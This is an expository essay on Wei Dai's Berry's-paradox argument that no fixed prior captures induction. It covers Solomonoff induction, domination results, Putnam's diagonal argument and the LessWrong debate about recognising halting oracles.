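# Wei Dai's argument from Berry's paradox that no fixed prior captures induction

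## What is a universal prior, and what does Berry's paradox have to do with it?

A Bayesian reasoner starts with some probabilities, called the prior, and revises them as evidence comes in. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed a prior meant to serve for every learning problem, and its advocates regard it as something close to a solution of the problem of induction. In *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction* (2012), a post on the web forum LessWrong, the computer engineer Wei Dai argued that no probability distribution can be a fully general prior, because any proposed distribution gives far too little probability to some object with a short description. The central device of his two-sentence argument comes from Berry's paradox, a puzzle about the smallest integer that cannot be defined in a given number of words.

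### Why induction needs a prior

Under Bayes' rule, a reasoner multiplies the prior probability of each hypothesis by the probability of the evidence under that hypothesis, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. The rule does not supply the priors, and a hypothesis with a prior of zero stays at zero whatever the evidence.

Giving every hypothesis the same prior probability is an obvious starting point, but it works only in limited cases. If an urn holds either only black balls or only white ones, and one knows nothing else, each hypothesis gets 1/2. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (Rathmanner and Hutter, 2011) shows two problems with extending this method. With infinitely many hypotheses, each would get a probability of zero. With finitely many, the result depends on which possibilities one counts. Suppose one draws 1,000 balls from an urn of unknown mixture,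 putting each one back. If every possible number of black balls drawn is equally likely, then drawing 0 is as likely as drawing 500. If every possible sequence of draws is equally likely, then drawing 500 is roughly 10^300 times as likely as drawing 0, because roughly that many sequences contain exactly 500 black balls and only one contains none.

Many Bayesians conclude that the prior expresses a person's assumptions. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, calls this the establishment view. On this view, rationality requires coherent probabilities and updating by Bayes' rule but leaves the prior open, and any prior will suit some circumstances and fail in others. Solomonoff's proposal goes against this view by dividing the probability unequally, with more going to simpler possibilities.

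### From Occam's razor to a formula

Occam's razor is the advice to prefer the simpler of two theories that fit the facts. Turning it into a prior requires a measure of simplicity, usually the length of the shortest complete description. Rathmanner and Hutter compare a random thousand-digit number with a string of one thousand 9s. The words "one thousand 9s in a row" describe the string completely, while the shortest complete description of the random number is more or less the number itself.

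Descriptions in English are too imprecise for mathematics, so the theory uses computer programs instead. The programs run on a fixed universal machine U, a computer that can imitate any other computer if given a suitable interpreter. The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of an object x is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes U output x. Occam's razor then becomes a rule that gives x the weight 2^(−K(x)). Each extra bit halves the weight, so an object that needs ten more bits than another gets about a thousandth of the other's weight.

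These weights must add up to at most 1. To ensure this, no program may be the beginning of another, as in the set 0, 10, 110, 111. Bédard (2025), in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory*, proves that this restriction is enough by matching each program with the stretch of numbers between 0 and 1 whose binary digits begin with that program. A program of n bits gets a stretch of length 2^(−n). Because no program begins another, the stretches don't overlap, so their total length is at most 1. This result is Kraft's inequality. For the four programs above, the sum is 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/8 = 1.

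Solomonoff's own prior, M, counts all the programs for x and not just the shortest:

M(x) = Σ 2^(−length(p)), summed over the minimal programs p whose output starts with x.

A program is minimal if cutting any bits off its end would stop it from producing x. Without this condition, the sum would also count copies of the same program with useless bits added to the end. In other words, M(x) is the chance that a program's output begins with x when each bit of the program is chosen by a fair coin toss.

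Since M(x) is the probability that a sequence begins with x, the values of M for all strings of a given length add up to at most 1. The sum can be less than 1 because some programs print x and then nothing more, which makes M(x0) + M(x1) less than M(x). Mathematicians call such an assignment a semimeasure. Dai's argument is about whole objects such as integers, for which a related version counts only the programs that output exactly x and halt.

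The definition leaves the choice of U open. Suppose an interpreter of c bits makes U behave like another universal machine, V. Every program of n bits for V then becomes a program of n + c bits for U, so changing from V to U raises K by at most c and shrinks M by at most a factor of 2^c, whatever x is. But for any string, however complicated, some universal machine has a one-bit program that prints it. Rathmanner and Hutter call this a "philosophical nuisance" and ask for a "natural" machine, though they admit that nobody has rigorously defined one. Sterkenburg takes the problem more seriously, because two choices of machine can give a particular sequence probabilities in any ratio.

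### How computable is it?

Dai's argument depends on the difference between describing a thing and computing it, and the theory distinguishes several grades of computability. The definitions below follow Hutter's *On Generalized Computable Universal Priors and their Convergence* (2005), but use more common names for two of the grades.

- A function is **computable** if a program can work out its value to any precision one asks for, and then stop.
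- It is **lower semicomputable** if a program can approximate the value from below, with estimates that only rise. (Hutter's word is "enumerable".)
- It is **limit-computable** if a program's successive estimates settle on the value but may go up and down on the way, with no way to know how close the current one is. (Hutter's word is "approximable".)

M is lower semicomputable, which means that M(x) can be approximated from below. We start with an estimate of zero, run all programs in parallel, and add a program's weight whenever its output turns out to start with x. The estimate never decreases, but we never know how far below M(x) it still is, since a program that has printed nothing for a billion steps may still print x. Rescaling M so that no probability is lost gives a proper probability distribution, but that distribution is only limit-computable.

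### What domination buys

A prior P *dominates* another distribution Q if there is a constant c > 0 such that P(x) ≥ c·Q(x) for every x. P may give some x less probability than Q does, but by at most a factor of 1/c. A prior is *universal for a class* if it dominates every member of that class. A prior can be universal for one class but not for a larger one, so the class needs to be named each time.

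M is universal for the class of lower semicomputable semimeasures. Hutter states the bound as

M(x) ≥ 2^(−K(ρ)) · ρ(x)

for every ρ in the class, where K(ρ) is the length of the shortest program that computes ρ in this weak sense. (Strictly, a further constant that depends on the machine belongs in the bound.) The reason is easiest to see if one thinks of M as a mixture. Take every semimeasure ν in the class, weight it by 2^(−K(ν)), and add them all up. No term in the sum is negative, so the sum is at least as large as any single term in it, and the term for ρ is just the right-hand side of the bound. The laborious part of the proof is to show that this mixture is itself lower semicomputable and that it agrees with M up to a constant factor.

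Suppose a predictor ρ has weight 2^(−10) in the mixture M, and predictors are scored by log loss. The loss at each step is −log₂ of the probability the predictor gave to the bit that came next, so a probability of 1/2 gives a loss of 1 bit and 0.9 gives about 0.15. Because successive probabilities multiply, the losses add, and ρ's total loss on a sequence x is −log₂ ρ(x). Taking logarithms in M(x) ≥ 2^(−10)·ρ(x) shows that M's total loss exceeds ρ's by at most 10 bits, however long the sequence is. If ρ gave probability 0.9 to each of a thousand bits that came, its total loss would be about 152 bits and M's at most about 162, while a predictor that gave 1/2 to every bit would lose 1,000. Sterkenburg proves the general version, in which M's total loss on any finite sequence exceeds a predictor's by at most −log₂ of that predictor's weight.

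He also doubts that the guarantee depends on simplicity. The guarantee follows from domination, which requires only that every member of the class have positive weight. People who value M for its guarantees may therefore want different things from a universal prior than people who value it because it embodies Occam's razor.

Domination also explains why M cannot be computable. If it were, a program could build a sequence bit by bit, each time choosing a next bit to which M gives a probability below 0.6. (One of the two possible bits must have a probability of at most 0.5, so a close enough approximation of M will always find one.) M's probability for the first n bits would then be below 0.6^n and shrink towards zero. But because a program generated the sequence, the predictor that forecasts it with certainty is in the mixture with some fixed weight, and M's probability can never fall below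 a fixed multiple of that weight. Sterkenburg traces the construction to Hilary Putnam, who used it in 1963 against Rudolf Carnap's inductive logic.

### Berry's paradox

Kolmogorov complexity is not computable either, because of Berry's paradox. Bédard measures the length of a description in syllables. English has finitely many syllables, so only finitely many descriptions have twenty syllables or fewer, and infinitely many whole numbers have no such description. Yet the phrase "the smallest number that cannot be described by twenty syllables or less" describes the smallest of those numbers in nineteen syllables. Bertrand Russell credited the puzzle to G. G. Berry, an Oxford librarian.

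The paradox is usually blamed on the word "described". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Reference and Paradox* (2008) groups it with the liar paradox ("this sentence is not true") and attributes both to a poor understanding of concepts such as truth and definability. On this view, a phrase defines a number only relative to a language. If a precise language L could express "definable in L in under N words", then for a large enough N the Berry phrase would itself be a phrase of L with fewer than N words, and it would define a number that no such phrase defines. So L cannot express its own definability. A richer language can express definability in L, and the Berry phrase is harmless there because it defines the least number that no short phrase of L defines.

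Alfred Tarski found the same pattern for truth in the 1930s. He proved that a consistent formal theory containing arithmetic cannot contain an adequate definition of its own truth, and he proposed a hierarchy of languages in which truth for each language is defined in a higher one. Many philosophers find the hierarchy heavy-handed because ordinary English has no visible levels, and according to the encyclopedia, there is no agreed solution to this family of paradoxes.

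Kolmogorov avoided the difficulty in another way, by replacing "description" with "program" (Ferbus-Zanda and Grigorieff 2008, *Kolmogorov Complexity in perspective*). Gregory Chaitin's *The Berry Paradox* restates the puzzle as the first positive integer that no program of under a billion bits can produce. This integer exists because there are only finitely many programs that short, and there is no contradiction because the phrase that picks it out is not a program. The phrase could be turned into a program only if K were computable. A very short program could then go through the integers, compute K for each, and stop at the first one for which K is a billion or more. That program would produce a number that no program so short can produce, which is a contradiction, so K is not computable.

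Chaitin's integer can be described in about a dozen words, but its weight, 2^(−K), is at most 2^(−1,000,000,000). Anyone who thinks those words should count as a description will find that weight much too small.

### The 2012 post and "actual" induction

Dai had raised a similar problem in 2005 in *is induction unformalizable?*, a message to a mailing list. He imagined aliens selling halting oracles, hypothetical devices that correctly determine whether any given program will ever stop, and complained that someone using a prior built on computer programs could never come to believe in one. He posted the Berry version to another discussion group in May, in *Berry's Paradox and universal distribution* (Dai, 2009), using almost the same words as he did three years later.

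*Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction* is a short list of puzzles about an approach that Dai thought was "on the right track". He asks whether complexity is objective, given the free choice of machine, and whether Solomonoff induction is the ideal or only an approximation to it. The first heading, "Apparent Unformalizability of 'Actual' Induction", covers two arguments. The first uses Tarski's theorem to argue that a prior built from descriptions in some strong formal logic gives probability zero to a device that decides every statement of that logic, since the logic cannot describe such a device. The second is the argument from Berry's paradox.

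Dai never defines "actual" induction, but he seems to mean the judgements about probability that we would endorse, rather than the way people in fact reason, mistakes included. A formula is correct only if it matches those judgements. In the Tarski argument, he contrasts the prior's zero with the "small but positive probability" that "we would assign". He later wonders whether a machine running on Solomonoff induction might do well enough in practice without having "what we'd consider correct beliefs". One reader objected that Solomonoff induction would not accept the Berry phrase as a description, because nobody can use it to compute the object. Dai agreed, but replied that a correct formalization should still give the object a higher probability "in order to satisfy our intuitions". He had recognized a way out of this argument in 2005, when he ended his message by asking whether our intuition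 might be flawed.

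## How does the argument work, and does it prove that no prior is universal?

Dai's 2012 argument is mostly arithmetic, but one step is disputable. For any prior P over a list of objects, such as the positive integers, the argument runs as follows.

1. Choose a tiny threshold ε. Dai uses 1/3^^^3, where 3^^^3 is an enormous number with a very short name.
2. At most 1/ε objects can have a probability of ε or more, since otherwise the total would exceed 1. So at least one of the first 1/ε + 1 objects has a probability below ε. Call the first such object x_P.
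3. The phrase "the least object to which P gives a probability below 1/3^^^3" picks out x_P, and the phrase is short.
4. A prior that favours simple things should give an object with an n-bit description a probability of roughly 2^(−n) or more. For 1,000 bits that is 2^(−1000), which is vastly more than 1/3^^^3.
5. P gives x_P less than 1/3^^^3, so P is not such a prior.

The disputed step is the fourth, because it may count descriptions that no program can carry out.

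The arrows are Donald Knuth's notation for very large numbers. One arrow is ordinary exponentiation, so 3^3 is 27. Two arrows build a tower of exponents, so 3^^3 is 3^(3^3), or 3^27, which is 7,625,597,484,987. Three arrows repeat the two-arrow operation, so 3^^^2 equals 3^^3, and 3^^^3 is a tower of 3s 7,625,597,484,987 levels high.

For example, suppose the prior is P(n) = 2^(−n), which gives 1 a probability of 1/2, 2 a probability of 1/4, and so on. The least n with a probability below 1/3^^^2 (about 1 in 7.6 trillion) is 43, which has a probability of about 1 in 8.8 trillion. A common code for the positive integers writes 43 in 11 bits (five zeros, then its binary form 101011), so a prior based on that code would give it a probability of 1/2048.

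With the threshold at 1/3^^^3, x_P for this P is the least integer above log₂(3^^^3). It is too large to write out, but a short program could compute it, given unlimited time and memory. The Solomonoff prior M therefore gives it far more probability than P does, and we can see that P falls short without accepting an uncomputable description. The same is true of any computable P with a short program. Whether to accept such descriptions matters only when P is uncomputable, as M is. The phrase that defines M's own x_P is not a program, and no short program outputs it, since M would otherwise give it a high probability.

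### What if P has a very long definition?

The phrase in step 3 refers to P by name, but a complete description of x_P would have to include P's definition. A reader of *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction* made this point in reply to Dai's claim that any formalization we can come up with would have a similar problem: "Technically not if P is sufficiently long and complex."

The objection is correct but has little force. If P's definition takes L bits and the rest of the phrase takes c bits, step 4 requires a probability of about 2^(−(L+c)). This exceeds 1/3^^^3 as long as L + c is smaller than log₂(3^^^3). Taking the logarithm only removes one level from the tower and multiplies the result by about 1.6. A tower of just four 3s already has about 3.6 trillion digits, so no formula that people could write down would be nearly long enough to reach the limit.

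A definition of P longer than that would avoid the clash at the threshold 1/3^^^3, but not at every threshold. Writing 1/3^^^n for a larger n takes only the few bits needed to write n, so for any P with a finite definition, the clash occurs at some threshold. The argument doesn't apply to distributions with no finite definition. Almost all distributions are of this kind, since there are uncountably many distributions and only countably many definitions, but nobody could propose one of them as a prior.

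### The version based on domination

The 2012 argument considers only one object, x_P, which is not enough to show that P fails to dominate another distribution. Domination allows any constant c > 0, so as long as P gives x_P some positive probability, a small enough c satisfies the condition for x_P. To get around this, Step 4 adds an assumption about how much probability an object with a short description should have.

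Abram Demski, whose blog post had prompted Dai's 2009 message, asked whether the paradox needs that assumption or follows "just from the assumption that the prior should dominate other priors". Dai answered with a stronger construction. For each positive integer n, let x_n be the least object that P gives a probability below 1/3^^^n. A new distribution P' gives each x_n the probability 1/3^n and every other object x the probability c·P(x), where c makes the total 1.

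P'(x_n) is more than 3^^^n / 3^n times as large as P(x_n). This bound is 3/3 = 1 for n = 1, 7,625,597,484,987 / 9 (about 847 billion) for n = 2, and 3^^^3 / 27 for n = 3. The ratio has no upper limit, so P does not dominate P', meaning that no constant c > 0 makes P(x) ≥ c·P'(x) true for every x.

Dai's definition needs a small repair, because the same object may be x_n for several values of n. If P gives the first object on the list less than 1/3^^^5, for example, then x_1 to x_5 are all that object, and the definition gives it five different probabilities. We can avoid this by setting

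P'(x) = ½·P(x) + the sum of 1/3^n over every n for which x_n = x.

The numbers 1/3, 1/9, 1/27, … add up to ½, so the total is still 1, and each x_n still gets at least 1/3^n. If P gives some object a probability of zero, then the first such object is x_n for every large enough n. P' gives that object a positive probability, which is enough to show that P does not dominate P'. The repaired P' is always at least half of P, so P' dominates P although P does not dominate P'.

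Demski had suspected that the phrase for x_P was ill-defined because it seemed to refer to every level of Tarski's hierarchy of languages at once. Dai replied that for any particular P, the phrase belongs at most one level above the language that defines P. Dai added that problems might arise if one tried to speak of all well-defined priors together, but that this would still leave "an easy way to shoot down any particular well-defined candidate", and Demski agreed.

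### What happens at each grade of computability

P' counts against P only if P' is one of the distributions P was supposed to dominate. We therefore need to know how hard P' is to compute.

Suppose first that P is computable. A program can go through the objects in order, compute P for each, and stop at the first one whose probability is below 1/3^^^n. If P's values can only be approximated to any desired precision, not computed exactly, the program may be unable to determine whether a value is just below the threshold or exactly on it. It can instead estimate each P(x) to within t/4, where t is the threshold, and accept the first x whose estimate is below 3t/4. Any x it accepts has probability below t, and the search must end because some object has probability below t/2. The x_n chosen this way may differ from Dai's, but the ratio is still unbounded. P' is also computable, so no computable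 prior dominates every computable distribution.

This theorem is older than Dai's construction. Hutter (2003), in *On the Existence and Convergence of Computable Universal Priors*, sorted 49 possible relations between classes of priors into four basic cases, two of them new. The 2005 version gives a proof with much smaller numbers. Hutter divides the integers into blocks that double in length (1, then 2 and 3, then 4 to 7, and so on). From the nth block he picks the number to which P gives the least probability, and he defines a new distribution Q that gives that number probability 1/(n(n+1)). These probabilities add up to 1.

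The smallest probability in a block cannot exceed the average, so P gives the chosen number at most 1/2^(n−1). In the twentieth block, P gives it at most 1/524,288 and Q gives it 1/420, which is at least 1,248 times as much. This ratio grows without limit as n increases. No number is chosen twice, because the blocks do not overlap. Hutter takes the least probable number in each block instead of searching for one below a threshold, so he needs no towers of exponents.

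Suppose next that P is only limit-computable. With a halting oracle, we could find out when a program's estimates of P(x) have settled. We could write a second program that checks the estimates after step m and halts if one leaves a given narrow band, then use the oracle to find out whether this program halts. By trying larger values of m, we would find a point after which the estimates stay in the band. P is therefore computable to any precision with the oracle, and so is P'.

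A program can do without the oracle by assuming that every other program runs forever and correcting its results whenever it sees one halt. Any one calculation would consult the oracle only finitely often, so its results eventually stop changing. P' is therefore limit-computable, and no limit-computable prior dominates every limit-computable distribution. Hutter proves the theorem the same way.

When the prior is M, finding x_n requires establishing that M(x) is below 1/3^^^n, but a program's low estimate of M(x) may still rise. The resulting P' is limit-computable. It is not lower semicomputable, because M dominates every lower semicomputable semimeasure but does not dominate P'. Dai's construction therefore shows that M is not universal for the limit-computable distributions. It does not contradict the theorem that M is universal for the lower semicomputable semimeasures, which Hutter credits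 to Leonid Levin.

The table below summarizes Hutter's results. Each row is a grade of prior, each column is a class, and each entry shows whether some prior of that grade dominates every member of that class.

| Grade of prior | Computable distributions | Lower semicomputable semimeasures | Limit-computable distributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computable | No | No | No |
| Lower semicomputable | Yes | Yes | No |
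| Limit-computable | Yes | Yes | No |
| No restriction | Yes | Yes | Yes |

M accounts for the "yes" entries in the second row. Rescaling M to a proper probability distribution gives those in the third.

### Universal for which class?

The last row of the table follows from the same mixture argument that shows M is universal. The argument works for any class whose members can be numbered 1, 2, 3, …, since each member can then have a positive weight. Programs can be numbered this way, and so can the definitions in a given formal language, so the argument covers the computable distributions, the limit-computable ones, and all those definable in that language. But the mixture may fall outside the class. A mixture of all the computable distributions is not computable, and a mixture of all the limit-computable ones is not limit-computable.

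The same holds for any precise language that contains ordinary arithmetic. If it can define P, it can also define P', because "the least x such that P(x) < 1/3^^^n" uses only arithmetic and P. So no prior definable in such a language dominates every distribution definable in it. A mixture of all these distributions exists, but defining it requires a richer language.

The construction proves that no prior P, even one without a finite definition, is universal for the class of all probability distributions. Every countable class has a universal prior, but for many natural classes that prior lies outside the class. The class of lower semicomputable semimeasures is unusual because it contains a universal prior for itself. Hutter mentions a larger class with the same property, the "cumulatively enumerable" semimeasures discovered by Jürgen Schmidhuber, and notes that there is no largest class that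 a limit-computable prior can dominate. This is because the repaired P' is limit-computable whenever P is, and it dominates everything P dominates and more.

"No prior is universal" is therefore true if it means universal for everything, and false if it means universal for some stated countable class.

### Putnam's diagonal argument

These results descend from Putnam's 1963 argument against Carnap's inductive logic. Putnam set two conditions on a method for predicting a sequence one item at a time. First, whenever the data follow a computable pattern, the method's probability for the next item in the pattern must eventually rise above 0.5 and stay there. Second, for any such pattern, it must be possible to compute how many further confirming items would be enough to lift the probability above 0.5. Putnam proved that no prior meets both conditions.

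Carnap responded by rejecting the first condition. He would consider only laws in which each item depends on a fixed number of items just before it, which excluded Putnam's example, a sequence with red at the prime-numbered positions. "No physicist would seriously consider a law like Putnam's prime number law," Carnap wrote. Putnam thought that existing scientific methods could establish such a law, and that any adequate reconstruction of those methods must be able to do the same.

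Putnam also believed that a different kind of method could escape the diagonal argument. As scientists propose hypotheses over time, the method always uses the earliest proposal that still fits the data. If the true hypothesis is ever proposed, the method will settle on it. Sterkenburg (2018), in *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine*, rejects this. The method depends on an outside supply of hypotheses, and no program can generate a list of exactly the computable ones. A Bayesian with the same supply could do equally well. Sterkenburg also points out that the diagonal argument applies to every method of prediction, since one can always build a sequence that goes against a computable method's forecast at each step.

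M seems to get around Putnam's argument by being only lower semicomputable, but its predictions are not even lower semicomputable, as Leike and Hutter (2015) first proved in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*. A prediction is the probability of the next bit given the bits so far, which is a ratio such as M(x1)/M(x). Estimates of the numerator and denominator both rise, so estimates of the ratio can rise or fall.

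In his March 2026 chapter, Sterkenburg gives a simpler proof. If a program could approximate M's predictions from below, it could also generate a sequence by writing 1s until it finds a point at which M gives the next 1 a probability above 0.5, writing a 0 there instead, and repeating this forever. It would always find another such point, because M's predictions converge on every computable sequence, including one that continues with 1s forever. The generated sequence is also computable, so M's predictions should converge on it. But M gives each of its infinitely many 0s a probability below 0.5, which is a contradiction.

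M's predictions are limit-computable, but Sterkenburg shows that allowing every limit-computable method as a possible predictor still gives no best one. With a halting oracle, Putnam's original construction can take any limit-computable method and produce a limit-computable sequence on which that method goes wrong. One can then add a halting oracle for machines that already have one, and so on up the arithmetical hierarchy, but the diagonal argument works again at every level. Sterkenburg concludes that there can be no universal prediction method.

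Putnam's result also limits how one can defend M. Neth, in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022), considers two common replies to critics. One is that M's uncomputability does little harm because computable methods can approximate it. The other is that the choice of universal machine matters little because the resulting predictions converge in the long run. These replies conflict because, by Putnam's argument, every computable approximation has some computable sequence that it never learns to predict.

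## Must an ideal reasoner give weight to things that can be described but not computed?

The theorems about classes of priors do not settle the fourth step of Dai's argument, that a short description should make x_P more probable even if no program can carry it out. Dai granted that Solomonoff induction does not count such descriptions, but held that a correct version of Occam's razor ought to. In the comments on *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction*, Adele_L asked where the "ought" came from, and thought the argument looked more like a reason to think that x_P deserves its tiny probability.

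Dai answered that, however we define P, we can't be certain that the laws of nature are computable, and uncomputable laws might let someone build a device that finds x_P and shows it to us. If the chance of this is 1 in 10^100, then our chance of seeing x_P is at least that, which is enormously more than 1/3^^^3. A reasoner who gives x_P a probability below 1/3^^^3 must therefore rule out the device with a confidence that no experiment could justify.

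As stated, the answer has a flaw when P is the Solomonoff prior M. A program can contain the string it prints, so M gives every n-bit string a probability of very roughly 2^(−n) or more. A string with a probability below 1/3^^^3 must therefore be about log₂(3^^^3) bits long, and no device in a universe like ours could print it. A much larger threshold avoids this problem. At 2^(−100,000), x_P has about 100,000 bits, or 12.5 kilobytes, which is small enough to email. If a formal version of the phrase takes 10,000 bits, the fourth step requires a probability of about 2^(−10,000), and the probability M gives is still too low by a factor of about 2^90,000.

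### The aliens' black box

The appeal to uncomputable physics comes from a story in Dai's 2005 message. An alien civilization tells us that some of the laws of physics are uncomputable, and that it can make black boxes that solve the halting problem, one query per hour. The aliens give us one box free and offer to sell more, provided nobody opens them. Scientists test the sample in every way they can think of and find no mistakes. Many people want to buy a box, but the AI that protects Earth from interstellar fraud forbids it. Its prior is a version of Solomonoff's, so it announces that halting oracles have zero probability and that the sample must have got every answer right by chance.

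Dai concluded that we would not behave like this AI. We might start out very doubtful, but enough evidence would convince us, whereas no evidence could raise the AI's probability above zero.

A reader of the 2012 post pointed out that M assigns probabilities to observations, and that any finite record of correct answers has a positive probability. That probability shrinks towards zero as the record grows, but so does the probability of any particular record of quantum coin tosses. This is right, but the two cases differ because M's mixture includes a predictor that treats the tosses as fair, which is all there is to know about them, but no predictor that gets the oracle's answers right for every program.

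### Stronger machines and richer languages

An obvious repair is to build the prior from programs for a machine with a halting oracle, which gives the aliens' box a positive probability. But such a machine cannot solve its own halting problem, so the new prior gives zero probability to a box that can. Dai concluded that the repair "just moves the problem up".

*Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (2026) confirms that the obstruction persists for any deterministic oracle, and explores a way round it. A reflective oracle answers questions about the probable outputs of machines that use that same oracle. It may answer at random when any definite answer would lead to a contradiction. The class of hypotheses built on such an oracle can include its own universal prior, whose predictions are computable given the oracle. This removes the regress from one machine to the next, but it doesn't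 satisfy Dai's fourth step. A machine searching for x_P may get random answers in the borderline cases that matter, so it need not settle on one object. Someone outside the system can still define x_P by the usual phrase, and the prior still gives it a weight below the threshold.

Dai had tried a more ambitious approach that skipped the hierarchy of machines and measured simplicity by the length of definitions in set theory, a language that can express nearly all of mathematics. In a language with n symbols, each definition of length l adds n^(−l) to the weight of the object it defines. With 50 symbols, a ten-symbol definition adds 1/50^10. A halting oracle and the x_P of the Solomonoff prior both have short definitions in set theory, so both get a reasonable weight.

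The proposal fails for a device that decides whether any statement of set theory is true. Suppose the device lights a green lamp for true statements, and a formula of set theory describes exactly which statements light it. One could then construct a statement that amounts to "the lamp stays dark for this statement". If the device is always right, the lamp lights for that statement exactly when it stays dark, which is a contradiction. So no such formula exists, and the set-theoretic prior gives the device a probability of zero. Dai thought it very unlikely, but not impossible, that anyone could have such a device.

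The Tarski argument in the 2012 post is the same argument with set theory replaced by a second-order logic, in which statements can be about all properties of things as well as the things themselves. It applies to any definable prior, whether or not the prior is built from definitions. Let T be the infinite sequence of correct verdicts on the sentences of a language L, listed in order. If a prior P gives T a positive probability, the probability P gives the next correct verdict must approach 1 as the verdicts come in, since otherwise the product of these probabilities would shrink to zero. After some point, say the thousandth verdict, P always gives the correct verdict a probability above 1/2. Truth in L can then be defined by listing the first thousand verdicts and taking each later verdict to be the one more probable under P, given those before it. If L contains arithmetic and can define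 P, this makes truth in L definable in L, which Tarski proved impossible. So every prior that L can define must give T a probability of zero.

A prior of this kind is strange even for objects it can describe. A commenter called cousin_it asked whether the description "0 if the continuum hypothesis is true, otherwise 1" would add weight to 0 or to 1. (The continuum hypothesis is a claim about the sizes of infinite sets that the standard axioms of set theory neither prove nor refute.) Dai replied that it adds weight to whichever number is correct, and that being unable to find out which is much like being unable to compute M. The two cases are only partly alike, because a longer calculation brings us closer to M(x), while no known calculation brings us closer to a weight that depends on the continuum hypothesis.

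Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI theorist who founded LessWrong, at first defended assigning the device zero probability. He argued that if the device reports truths about the universe and is part of that universe, someone could ask it about its own answer to that same question, and no consistent answer exists. Dai replied that his device reports only on the sentences of one logic, which is a simpler subject than the universe containing the device. Dai's reply seems correct, because a richer language can define which sentences of that logic are true.

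Yudkowsky then tried to describe the device within second-order logic after all. He fixed a set theory, ST, and had the device print "true" for any sentence that holds in every set. Dai tested this with "ST is false". He took ST to describe the universe of all sets, which is too big to be a set, so no set satisfies ST. Yudkowsky's device would then print "true" where Dai's would print "false". Yudkowsky answered that some models of set theory contain smaller models of it, so the output would depend on which model one had in mind. Both said the subject was beyond their expertise, and they left the point unresolved.

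### Could anyone recognize a halting oracle?

In *RE: is induction unformalizable?* (2005), the AI researcher Ben Goertzel replied to Dai's alien story that a finite mind cannot distinguish "uncomputable" from "uncomputable with my resources". He reasoned that no evidence such a mind could grasp would favour one over the other, so it should give them the same probability. He thought induction could be formalized, but only by basing probabilities on the evidence a particular finite system has encountered. He also thought Dai's paradox would never come up in any such system's experience.

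The premise is plausible, but the conclusion does not follow from it. Anything uncomputable is also uncomputable with my resources, but a program that needs 10^100 steps is computable in principle and still beyond my resources. The two probabilities are equal only if such cases have probability zero. When evidence fails to separate two hypotheses, Bayes' rule leaves their relative probabilities as the prior set them. Goertzel's observation therefore makes the choice of prior more important, since no later evidence will correct it.

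The question came up again after Dai's *Metaphilosophical Mysteries* (2010), which claimed that a Bayesian with a prior based on Turing machines could never realize that the prior was wrong. One commenter proposed a box that imitates a halting oracle but reports that a program halts only if there is a proof of this shorter than 3^^^3 bits. The box is computable, so such a prior gives it a positive probability, and the commenter believed that all the computing power in the universe could not distinguish it from a real oracle.

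Dai found a test that would distinguish a real halting oracle from the impostor. Suppose the impostor looks for proofs in a formal system S. A program D lists every program that S can prove halts using a proof shorter than 3^^^3 bits, then checks whether D itself is on the list. If it is, D loops forever, and if not, D halts. If S proves only truths, D cannot be on the list, because S would then have proved that a looping program halts. So D halts, but S has no proof of this under 3^^^3 bits. A real oracle will answer that D halts, while the impostor will find no proof and answer that it doesn't.

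The test does not require anyone to run D, which answers the objection that the universe will not last long enough to run it. D's text is short, the box needs only the text, and we already know the correct answer from the reasoning above. A better objection was that the test works only for someone who can guess S or a stronger system. Even if the box passed the test for every system we tried, we could not be sure we hadn't missed one.

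A simpler impostor needs to store only one number. There are about 2.2 trillion strings of 40 bits or fewer, so the number of them that are halting programs can be written in 41 bits. A box that stores this number can run all the programs in parallel until that many have stopped. The rest will never stop, so the box can answer correctly for every program of 40 bits or fewer. The calculation would take extremely long, but running time doesn't affect M. The AI in Dai's story was therefore wrong to speak of pure chance. M gives a perfect record on these programs a probability of at least 2^(−41) times a constant, however many of them the scientists ask about, while a thousand lucky guesses would have a probability of 2^(−1000).

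Tests on longer programs would expose this impostor, but a box with a longer number would pass them. Suppose a reasoner gave a real oracle a prior probability of 2^(−200). Once the tests had eliminated every impostor with a prior above 2^(−230), that reasoner would begin to favour the real oracle. A reasoner using M would instead switch to the next impostor each time one was eliminated. One participant in the discussion described favouring the real oracle as the natural response, since ruling out ways of cheating makes us more confident that the box is real.

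*Physics and metaphysics looks at computation* treats verifying an oracle as a case of the general problem of induction, which is how to infer the rule a box follows from its inputs and outputs. On this view, the difficulty of confirming that a box is an oracle is no special reason to give that hypothesis a probability of zero. No finite set of observations proves that gravity will work tomorrow, yet we do not give the law of gravity a probability of zero.

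### Can any prior do what Dai asks?

Another commenter, Manfred, agreed with Adele_L, arguing that weights based on description length would add up to infinity. But within any one precise language, Kraft's inequality keeps the total to at most 1 for definitions, just as it does for programs. There is a prior that gives every object definable in L a weight based on the length of its shortest definition. The fourth step fails for this prior only because one can use the prior itself to define a new x_P in a richer language than L.

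Every prior over infinitely many objects has an x_P, so no prior with a short definition can give its own x_P the weight Dai asks for. Dai concluded that no formula captures induction. One can equally conclude that the demand is unreasonable, which is how Adele_L's suggestion is best understood. Human beliefs would not meet the demand either. If a person's degrees of belief at some moment form a distribution with a short enough definition, that distribution has its own x_P. The person can raise the probability of x_P when someone points it out, but the revised beliefs will have a new x_P. This willingness to revise may be what we find reasonable in the alien story, and it differs from having the right prior at the start.

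Dai knew that the argument depends on trusting our intuition. In *Metaphilosophical Mysteries*, he wrote that a mind intuitively seems defective if it cannot see that the universal prior is wrong, and then asked whether that intuition was correct.

In Dai's 2009 thread, Demski conceded that x_P is well defined for any given P, but still expected any solution to the older paradoxes of truth to apply to this one too. Under the existing solutions, neither a prior meant to cover every level of language nor the language used to state it would be well defined. Demski also allowed that a good theory might still be subject to Dai's argument and "give a good story as to why the situation is acceptable". Separately, he questioned whether description length alone should determine an object's probability. If being impossible to compute also makes an object less probable, the fourth step is no longer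 supported.

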